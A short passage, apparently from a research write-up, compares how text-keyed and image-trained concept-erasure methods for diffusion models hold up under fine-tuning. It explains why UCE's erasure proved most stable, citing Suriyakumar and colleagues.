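After fine-tuning, models treated with the text-keyed methods ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD could draw an erased object when the prompt named a different one, such as an automobile in response to "airplane". The image-trained methods SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands did better in this one respect, as their models did not make this error.

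UCE's erasure was the most stable under further training, even though the inversion tests had shown that it leaves the image prior almost intact. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that this is because UCE maps the name directly to a more general concept. Once the model responds to a celebrity's name almost as it does to "person", training on other people's names is unlikely to separate the two again.
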